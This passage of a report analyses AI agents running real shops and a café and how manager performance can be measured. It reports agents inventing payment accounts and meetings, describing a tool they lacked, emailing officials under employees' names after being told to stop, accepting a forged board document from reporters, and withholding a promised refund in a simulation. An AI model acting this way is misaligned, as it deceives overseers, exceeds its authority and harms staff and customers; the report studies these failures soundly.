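Researchers could test compounding more directly by copying a simulated run on day 100, inserting one false stock count into one copy, and letting both continue to the end. They would need to repeat this many times, because two copies of an agent can act differently by chance. If the copies with the false count made more new errors than the others, and the difference grew with time, the errors would be compounding. If the difference shrank after a few weeks, the agents would be recovering.

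## Results from real shops and cafés run by AI

In the real businesses that agents have run so far, people have bought stock, employed the staff and stepped in when an agent made a mistake. The results reflect their work as well as the agent's, so the amount of help matters as much as the profit in judging the agent.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the products, set prices, kept notes on its cash and took requests from Anthropic's staff on Slack. Andon Labs' employees filled the fridge and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

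Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the shop lost money. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out. One employee started a craze for metal cubes as a joke, and the shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of them and priced them below cost.

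Claudius also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. An employee questioned why it offered 25% off to Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all its customers. Claudius agreed this was a problem and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Like the YC-Bench agents that ignored their own rules, it could identify a remedy but did not stick to it.

Claudius recovered from one strange episode. On March 31, it invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After noticing that the date was April 1, it recorded in its notes a meeting at which Anthropic's security team had explained that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke, and then returned to normal work. The meeting never took place, so the recovery involved another false belief.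 Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius, but that better tools and instructions could probably fix many of the failures.

### Everything for a dollar

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with total sales of just over $14,000. None had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from Andon Labs staff, according to the company's *Safety Report* (2025).

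One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a happy hour in which everything cost $1 and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. When a customer asked to buy credit for later, the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer asked for 1,000 of these credits and got $50,000 of credit for $1,000. Moments later, the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit.

After someone asked whether the happy hour made financial sense, the agent calculated that the goods would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders. Its message still listed Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection".

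Here one error clearly made the next more expensive, because the $1 price led to the cheap credit, which then paid for itself. The agent repaired much of the damage, but only after a person questioned it, and no one had delivered a car yet. A shop that had already shipped the goods would have had to ask for them back.

Questioning an agent didn't always expose its errors. When a founder of Andon Labs asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it used Amazon, it described a shopping-cart tool that it didn't have. When he asked further, it gave the tool's name and a list of its inputs. A list of the agent's actual tools would have shown that it had no such tool. Andon Labs has other agents check the conversations for misconduct, but each sees only a short stretch of messages and often can't tell whether a statement is true.

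### What improved in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried to fix the first shop's faults. They switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. They also gave it software for tracking customers and orders, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. A second agent, Seymour Cash, became its chief executive, and a third designed and sold merchandise.

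The business grew to machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

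The people overseeing Claudius found a recurring mistake, added a check and got better results, which supports the argument that people can correct an agent as they would any other machine. It is unclear how much each change contributed, because they made several over the same months and the staff were also getting tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

The attempt to stop the discounts shows that curbing one kind of giveaway can lead to more of another. After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused over a hundred requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many.

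Suppose the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 each month. Cutting the discounts by 80% would save $160, while tripling the refunds would cost an extra $200. A supervisor who counted only discounts would think the problem was nearly solved. Anthropic notes that Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

The two agents also distracted each other. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs saw similar behaviour and reports that agents' language seems to grow more extreme over time as they respond to themselves and each other. In one case, when its staff were slow to handle customers' refunds, the chief executive agent filled its notes with warnings of a nuclear payment apocalypse. In the worst cases, agents stopped using their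 tools efficiently. This behaviour looks like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured. Firmer instructions eventually stopped some of this behaviour at Anthropic.

Many of the agents' other bad decisions caused little harm because someone intervened. The examples in this table come from Andon Labs and Anthropic.

| What an agent decided to do | What stopped it |
|---|---|
| Sell MacBooks for $5 each to people posing as an Andon Labs employee | A person had to make the final purchase |
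| Email MIT to license algorithms for a customer who claimed to have $1 million | A human reviewer blocked the email |
| Agree a fixed price in advance for a large amount of onions | An employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts |
| Hire a customer as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage | An employee told it that it had no authority to hire |
| Declare that a customer had become the company's chief executive | The people overseeing the project restored Seymour |

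Approval before payment clearly prevented losses that no later reminder could have reversed.

### Reporters against the machine

Anthropic's staff had grown used to Claudius, so the company put a machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom and invited reporters to test the setups from both phases. The AI Incident Database's *Andon Labs* records that the agent repeatedly set prices to zero and approved inappropriate purchases. The reporters persuaded it to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to *Il Sole 24 Ore*.

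They also produced a forged document in which the company's board suspended Seymour's powers and stopped all for-profit sales. Seymour discussed it with Claudius and accepted it, and everything became free again. The second agent offered little protection because neither agent checked the document with anyone outside the newsroom.

Most shoppers wouldn't go to such trouble for a snack, so an ordinary office machine would lose less. But the losses do show that phase two's better record depended partly on its customers. An owner could prevent this kind of loss with a rule in the harness that blocks any price below cost, whatever a customer says.

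### Five months at Andon Market

Luna's shop, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Its rent is $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). That comes to $270,000 over the three-year lease, almost three times Luna's $100,000 budget.

Luna handled much of the opening competently. It advertised jobs, interviewed about 20 people, arranged rubbish collection and had an alarm system installed. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice 13 days after the opening, mentions growing revenue, goods from local artists sold on consignment, and a book club, but also says that some customers came only out of curiosity about the AI.

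Luna also made mistakes in other basic tasks. It failed to schedule anyone to work on the shop's second day, according to Moneywise, and it bought too many candles, as Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports. It also predicted that the shop would be profitable within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely.

After about five months, the shop run by the AI agent Luna had taken in around $20,000 and had just over $60,000 of its budget left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report from mid-September. Sales of about $4,000 a month wouldn't cover the rent even if the goods cost nothing. Luna's pricing can't have helped, since it was asking $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25.

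The AI cost another $20,000 or so, about as much as the shop's total sales. That is roughly $130 a day, not counting any time people spend checking Luna's work.

The published figures leave out some of the costs. If the shop took in $20,000 and its balance fell by $40,000, it spent about $60,000. Five months' rent and the AI bill would come to $57,500, leaving $2,500 for stock, furnishings and two full-time employees' wages. Andon Labs probably pays some of these bills separately. If the AI bill is one of them, the trial has used up at least $60,000, not $40,000.

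People also do much of the work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and fill the shelves. Fortune (2026) reports that they work for Luna but have contracts with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. An Andon Labs employee was Luna's main human contact, and software alerts the company when Luna breaks its instructions. etailment reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees themselves looked out for it.

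### The policy that Luna forgot

In the best-documented error at Andon Market, which lasted for months, Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written after the shop opened. According to Goryachev, the policy called for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and further violations could lead to dismissal.

One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna took no action on any of the late arrivals. Since only six shifts started on time, the third late arrival came by the ninth shift at the latest. If the employee had no valid excuses and worked several shifts a week, Luna should have issued a warning by then.

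The error ended when someone at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. News Anyway reports that Luna recommended "parting ways" and that people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. LobsterBlog, citing an article in *TIME*, reports instead that Luna first proposed a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after a manager at Andon Labs had made clear that the company wanted this.

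Luna's policy called for a warning. If nobody warned the employee before the dismissal, the company skipped a step in the policy that its co-founder Lukas Petersson cited to justify the decision. In its own post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company calls the case "a single event". A single case in which people steered the outcome is weak evidence of how Luna would manage staff alone.

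In July, Luna responded the same way to another late arrival. An employee told Luna to expect a half-hour delay, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on Claude Fable 5, logged "no issue". News Anyway places this after the dismissal. If so, finding the policy once didn't change how Luna applied it.

Luna overlooked late arrivals many times, but there is no sign that overlooking one made it more likely to overlook the next. The errors would have compounded if employees had learned that lateness had no consequences and started coming in later. A simple program could have counted the late arrivals and shown Luna the policy after the third, but Luna or a person would still have had to decide whether an excuse was good enough.

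### Eggs without a stove

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. PBS reported that by mid-May the café had sold just over $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money went toward setting up the café, so these figures are a poor guide to how it would do in an ordinary month.

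Mona could do parts of the job without help. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the post, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Human baristas make the coffee, serve the customers and correct some of Mona's mistakes.

Mona's purchasing was much worse. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. In both cases, Mona responded to a real problem with another mistake, so an agent's fix shouldn't count as a repair until someone has checked that it works.

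Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, according to The Star's *The barista is human* (2026). Petersson blames Mona's limited context, because Mona forgets past orders that are no longer in it. If the café used 100 napkins a day, 6,000 would last two months and mainly take up storage space. Mona's mistakes with bread mattered more. On some days it bought far too much, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. A list of open orders and a daily alarm would address both the over-ordering and the missed deadlines without a better model.

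Another mistake came back after a person had corrected it. Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name because it expected officials to answer a human more quickly. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did the same thing under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. A safer fix than telling Mona again would be to block any email signed in an employee's name until that employee approves it.

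### One company behind the trials

Andon Labs ran or helped to run all of these businesses. The company advertises organisations "without humans in the loop" in its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, so it has a commercial interest in what the trials seem to show. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing.

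The published accounts don't necessarily make the agents look better than they are. Andon Labs has reported many embarrassing failures, and an order of 120 eggs for a café with no stove gets more attention than a month of correct bread orders. But these accounts can't give an error rate, because nobody has counted the ordinary decisions that the agents got right.

The trials are also few and closely related. Most of the agents ran on versions of Claude, and Andon Labs built much of the software around them. Anthropic and Andon Labs both suspect that training models to be helpful made the agents too generous with customers, so the repeated discounts may have the same cause. The early results come from models that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

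Andon Market has run long enough to provide a little evidence about survival. If it got through its first 22 weeks without a fatal failure, the 95% upper bound on its weekly risk of such a failure is about 13%. That bound applies to Luna with Andon Labs correcting its mistakes and probably paying some of its bills.

To estimate how Luna would do alone, Andon Labs would have to record every human intervention and what the mistake would have cost if nobody had stepped in. An owner who visits once a week could manage with an agent that needs one reminder a month, but would still need a part-time manager if someone had to check every order before payment and every rota against labour law.

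## How managerial performance can be measured

Andon Market spent more than it took in during its first five months, but so do many new shops with human managers. Luna may have managed it badly, or the rent may have been too high for any manager. Nobody ran a similar shop nearby with a person in charge, so the accounts can't show which explanation is right.

A manager is only one influence on a business's results. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, cite a 2007 study that attributed 13.4% of the variation in companies' return on assets (a year's profit as a share of what the company owns) to the chief executive, 19.1% to the company, 11.8% to the industry and 3.6% to the calendar year, leaving 52.1% unexplained. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle analysed 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers and found that the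 other managers also affected results, though less than the chief executive did.

Some results arrive long after the decision that caused them. A manager who cuts staff training may have a good year and leave the next manager with poor service. A business also has several aims. Claude Opus 4.6 saved money in a simulation by not paying a refund it had promised, which would count in its favour in a ranking by profit alone.

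Even when a business has a single aim and its results arrive quickly, a real difference between managers can take years to detect. Suppose a shop's monthly profit varies with a standard deviation of $4,000 for reasons unrelated to its manager, and a better manager would add $1,000 a month. If two such shops were compared, one under each manager, it would take about 250 months, or 21 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

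### Executives who change firms

Researchers can separate a manager's influence from the firm's by following the same person to a second firm. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked just over 500 top managers across about 600 American firms, using records from 1969 to 1999. Each manager had spent at least three years in each firm. The statistical model was, in words,

result = year + firm + firm's current circumstances + manager + unexplained remainder

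If a firm does unusually well under one manager, and that manager's next firm also does better than its history would predict, the model attributes the improvement common to both firms to the manager. Managers in the top quarter raised return on assets by about 3 percentage points, and those in the bottom quarter lowered it by about 3.

The main objection is that firms choose their managers. A board that has already decided to expand may hire someone known for expanding, and the firm might have grown just as much under someone else. Bertrand and Schoar tested this by pretending that each manager had joined the second firm three years early. The link between the manager's record at the first firm and events at the second almost disappeared for most measures, so the changes generally came after the manager arrived. But a board could postpone its plans until the new manager starts, and Bertrand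 and Schoar don't claim to measure a causal effect.

An AI system could supply much better evidence of this kind, because copies of it can manage many shops at once. The existing trials don't provide it, because Andon Labs' shop and café are in different countries and trades and run on different companies' models.

### How much of a manager's record is luck

In 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza argued that most of the measured effect of chief executives on company performance is due to chance. According to Quigley and Graffin, he analysed real companies in the usual way and found that chief executives accounted for 17.7% of the variation in return on assets. He then replaced every company's returns with random numbers and repeated the analysis 100 times. Chief executives still appeared to account for 13.3% of the variation on average. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the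 variation was clearly distinguishable from chance.

This happens because the method fits a separate average to each chief executive's few years in office, and averages of random numbers differ. Quigley and Graffin's sample has 20,348 yearly results from 3,627 chief executives in 1,399 firms, so the method fits 2,228 more averages than it would need for the firms alone. In random data, each extra average accounts for about one 20,348th of the variation, so together they should account for 10.9%, close to the 11.0% that Quigley and Graffin found.

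They object that Fitza ignored a standard correction for this problem. With the correction, the effect was 13.0% in their real data and zero in random data. They prefer multilevel modelling, which accounts for executives belonging to firms and firms to industries. With that method, the effect was about 22% in real data and 0.1% in random data.

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses. His original random numbers were independent from year to year, but real luck can last. If a shop's only rival closes, sales may stay high for three years, and the manager who happened to be in charge will look skilled. Quigley and Graffin's correction removes luck that changes every year, which isn't enough to remove lasting luck.

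Researchers with 20 years of data on thousands of companies disagree about whether the chief executive explains almost none of the variation in company performance or more than a fifth of it, so we can't learn much about an AI manager from a few months of one shop's accounts.

### Scoring what managers do

The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen measured practices instead of results. For a study published in 2007, their interviewers telephoned managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as how it tracked production and dealt with poor performance. The interviewers didn't know the firms' financial results, and the managers didn't know that anyone was scoring them. Firms with higher scores were more productive and more profitable.

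That is a correlation, and successful firms may have more money to spend on good practices. Bloom and other colleagues later gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India, and reported in 2013 that better practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year. The result makes a causal effect more plausible, at least for factories like those.

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to scoring AI decisions. Its benchmark is also called CEO-Bench but is unrelated to the simulated software company. A model receives conflicting advice from four simulated executives and must move money between a company's divisions. A fixed program then checks whether the plan obeys the company's limits, takes account of the conflicting advice and earlier decisions, and is suitably bold or cautious. Most of the 13 scenarios have several strategies that count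 as good. The five models tested, all small or dated, were best at obeying the limits and mostly weakest at judging how bold to be.

Such scores are quick to collect and depend less on luck, but they are only as good as the designers' idea of a good decision. Dai and colleagues ran each model only once per scenario. Qwen-Plus averaged 60 on the easy scenarios and 87 on the hardest ones, which may reflect the small number of scenarios more than the model's ability.

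Interviewing an agent would be a poor way to score it. Luna wrote a sensible lateness policy but didn't apply it, and another of Andon Labs' agents described a tool it didn't have. An assessor would have to score the record of what the agent did, for example by checking how many late deliveries it followed up within two days.

### Managers chosen by lottery

Random assignment removes the problem that firms choose their managers. In *How do you identify a good manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned managers to teams in a laboratory. According to an earlier version of the work, *How Do You Find A Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2024), the method gives each manager several teams and accounts for every member's individual skill. A good manager is one whose teams consistently produce more than their members' skills would predict. Weidmann and colleagues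 report that good managers had roughly twice as much effect on a team's performance as good workers.

People who volunteered to be in charge did worse than those chosen by lottery, partly because they overestimated their abilities, especially their social skills. Skill at economic decisions predicted who would manage well, while age, gender and ethnicity did not. An owner therefore can't take a manager's confidence as evidence of ability, and the same caution applies to Luna's forecast that its shop would be profitable within three months.

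The main objection to a laboratory task is that it is short and involves no lease, suppliers or regular customers. Weidmann and colleagues partly answer this with a separate study of retail store managers. An increase of one standard deviation in manager quality was associated with $4.1 million (25%) more in yearly sales per store. But this correlation may not be causal, since a chain may give its best managers its best stores, and higher sales don't necessarily mean higher profit.

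If managers really differ that much, the result of an AI trial could depend on which human manager the AI is compared with. For example, if manager quality is normally distributed and one standard deviation is worth 25% of sales, an AI that sold 20% less than the average manager would still outsell about one human manager in five.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Simulations avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can repeat the same year as often as they like. How many repeats they need depends on how much a system's results vary. If *v* is the standard deviation between runs as a share of the average, and *d* is the difference between two systems as a share of the same average, then the number of runs for each system is about

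n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v/d)² ≈ 15.7 × (v/d)²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Doubling the variation quadruples the number of runs needed.

Shi and colleagues report that the most profitable combination of model and harness in MerchantBench, Qwen3.7-Max in the richer harness, had a variation of 55.1%. The variation was 10.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 in the same harness and 3.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the simpler one.

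| Variation between runs | Runs per system to detect a 20% difference | Difference detectable with three runs each | Difference detectable with five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 23% | 18% |
| 30% | 36 | 69% | 53% |
| 55% | 119 | 126% | 97% |

MerchantBench and CEO-BENCH use three runs, and E-Commerce Bench and Vending-Bench 2 use five. With three runs and 55% variation, the test would probably detect a difference only if one system earned more than twice as much as the other. The formula also underestimates the number of runs needed when samples are small, because researchers have to estimate the variation from the same few runs. At 10% variation, six runs would be safer than four.

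The 55% figure is uncertain because it comes from only three runs. If the results are normally distributed, the true variation could be as low as 29% or several times higher than 55%. Even at 29%, detecting a 20% difference would take more than 30 runs of each system.

CEO-BENCH results vary even more. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol's one large profit and two bankruptcies give a variation of 173%, and detecting a 20% difference would take about 1,200 runs. Chen and colleagues put the model fees for the best run at $153, so 1,200 runs could cost up to about $180,000. Many university groups couldn't afford that, though a large AI company easily could.

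Researchers can reduce the number of runs needed by testing both systems in the same simulated markets, with the same surges in demand and the same downturns, and comparing the results market by market. If the two systems' results have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number of runs, from 119 to about 60. CEO-BENCH suits this method because its parts draw their random numbers separately. For example, market research reveals new customer groups in the same order whatever the agent does elsewhere. But Chen and colleagues have so far used the same set of random numbers for every run, so a model's score may partly reflect how well its approach suited that one market.

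### What a score rewards

CEO-BENCH's headline results are each model's best run, which favors erratic systems. Suppose one system earns $100,000 on average with 10% variation, and another earns $80,000 with 55%. The expected best of three runs is about $108,000 for the first and $117,000 for the second, so the worse system would probably rank first. Chen and colleagues plot all three runs and publish the agents' records, so readers can check for this. But an owner gets only one run, so the average, the worst result and the share of bankruptcies are more useful than the best result.

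A score based on final cash also rewards running a business down, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in its best run. Suppose company A ends with $2 million and no customers, while company B ends with $1.5 million and customers who bring in $100,000 of profit a month. Ranking by cash puts A first, but B would overtake it within six months. Researchers could give some credit for remaining customers, or hide the end date so the agent can't prepare for it.

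Other tricks exploit the simulator, such as winning over Vending-Bench's simulated suppliers with empty promises. Persuasion works less well against fixed rules, though an agent may still find a loophole in them. One test is to move the agent to a second simulator with different rules and see whether it keeps its advantage.

Survival alone is an equally poor measure. Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt in CEO-BENCH, but even its best run lost about 96% of the company's money. Leaving the $1 million in a bank account would have done better than the best runs of 13 of the 16 models. A report on survival should therefore include how much of the starting money remained and how often the agent acted.

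### Perfection, a simple rule or a person

Claude Fable 5's best CEO-BENCH run ended with $12.6 million, more than 12 times its starting money and 80% of what the fixed program made. The total was 0.6% of the $2.2 billion that Chen and colleagues estimated was attainable, which no person or program has come close to. They calculated this by adding up the revenue from all 26 customer groups at the highest prices the market could support, then subtracting costs and an allowance for friction.

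Comparing a manager with a perfect one shows how much room for improvement may remain, but it doesn't help an owner choose a manager, because nobody can hire a perfect one.

Comparing the language model with a simple, fixed rule is a better test of whether the model adds anything. If the rule earns as much as the model, the owner has no reason to pay for the model or accept its odd mistakes. To test the rule fairly, its designers should choose its settings in one set of simulated markets and report its score in another, which CEO-BENCH didn't do.

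An owner can judge an AI agent by comparing it with the manager it would replace, with all costs included. Suppose a shop makes $120,000 a year before management costs under a human manager who earns $70,000. Under an agent it makes $90,000, and the agent's fees and supervision cost $30,000. The agent is the worse manager, but the owner keeps $60,000 instead of $50,000. The owner might still prefer the human if the agent had a higher chance of ruining the shop.

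The human results so far are a weak substitute. MerchantBench's three players were beginners, and they used a visual dashboard instead of the agents' tools. An experienced seller would probably have earned more. But the players had none of their own money at stake, so they may have taken risks that a shopkeeper wouldn't. CEO-BENCH has no human players, so it can't show whether an ordinary founder would beat the models or go bankrupt too.

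### How often people make mistakes

Human managers set a lower standard than people may expect, at least for record-keeping. Nicole DeHoratius and Ananth Raman checked nearly 370,000 stock records in 37 stores of one large retailer and reported in 2008 that 65% were wrong. Theft and mislaid goods cause many such errors, so 65% isn't the managers' own error rate, but an AI whose stock records were wrong half the time would still have had more accurate records than those stores did overall.

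People and agents ran the same shop in MerchantBench, so the share of their orders that had problems can be compared directly. Among the people's orders, 12.5% had at least one problem, such as a refund or a late shipment. The rate for the 16 combinations of model and harness ranged from 9.2% to 19.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol in the richer harness had the lowest rate but finished with only about a quarter as much money as the people.

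Total fines and fines per order can also rank managers differently. The people paid more than four times as much in total fines as Qwen3.7-Max did in the richer harness, but slightly less per order (0.60 yuan against 0.67).

For much of a shop manager's work, there is no fair way to compare an AI with human managers. The accounts of Andon Market describe how often Luna overlooked an employee's lateness, but nobody seems to have counted how often human managers overlook breaches of rules they wrote, misjudge bulk orders or dismiss staff unfairly.

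### A more informative trial

No field experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned whole businesses to human or AI management for months. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that field experiments are more promising as evidence than laboratory ones, but harder to design, carry out and finance. Several of the field experiments it covers involve fairly simple tasks.

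The closest study in length is *Selling in the Wild* (2026), which covers 100 websites over 153 days, from May to September 2026. Software randomly gave each visitor one of two AI sales assistants or none, and on 20 of the sites some visitors got a human assistant. The study measured revenue per visitor, among other outcomes. Randomising visitors works for a chat window because a conversation mainly affects the person having it. But a manager's choice of stock affects every customer, so a trial of management has to randomise whole shops.

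In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. One group supervised an AI that handled suitable chats, and the other worked without it. The experiment lasted 17 days in August 2024. The company gave the system to everyone the next day, so the groups could not be compared over a longer period. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) randomly assigned teams to a human manager, an AI manager or no manager, but it used a short online game and studied how people perceive managers.

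A chain or franchise with many similar shops could run a trial that randomly assigns each shop to a human manager, an AI manager, or a human manager working with an AI. Each shop would keep its arrangement for at least a year, so that the trial covered every season.

Suppose the standard deviation of yearly profit across shops is 30% of the average, and the chain wants to detect a 10% difference between groups. It would need 142 shops in each of three groups, or 426 in total. If each shop's profit has a correlation of 0.8 with its profit the year before, adjusting for the earlier year cuts this to 51 shops in each group, or 153 in total. *Selling in the Wild* similarly measured every site for two months before introducing any assistant.

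The chain should publish its measures before the trial starts, or it could later pick whichever one favoured the result it wanted. Profit after all management costs would be the obvious main measure. Others could include staff turnover, complaints, breaches of labour law and the value of stock thrown away. Whoever judges the complaints shouldn't know which kind of manager ran the shop.

The trial also needs a log of every time someone from outside the shop steps in, with the hours spent and the reason. The log should include shops with human managers, since they also get help from head office. If people take over a shop from its AI manager, its results must still count in the AI group. Suppose 45 of 50 AI-run shops make $60,000 each, and the chain takes over the other five after each has lost $100,000. Leaving those five out would give an average profit of $60,000, when the true average is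 $44,000.

The owners would have to decide beforehand how to treat software updates. They could freeze the model and harness for the year, which would give a clear result, but the system tested may be out of date by the end. Or they could allow updates and treat the trial as a test of the whole service, including the provider's mistakes. In either case, shops that share a model can all fail from the same fault, so 51 AI-run shops provide less evidence about AI management in general than 51 human managers do about human management.

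Even a trial of this size would provide little evidence about whether AI management makes shops more likely to close. If 2% of human-run shops close in a normal year, the chain should expect about one closure among 51 shops. Detecting that AI management had doubled the rate to 4% would take about 1,140 shops in each group. A smaller chain could count near misses, such as days when a shop came close to running out of cash, but it would have to assume that near misses lead to closures equally often under human and AI managers.
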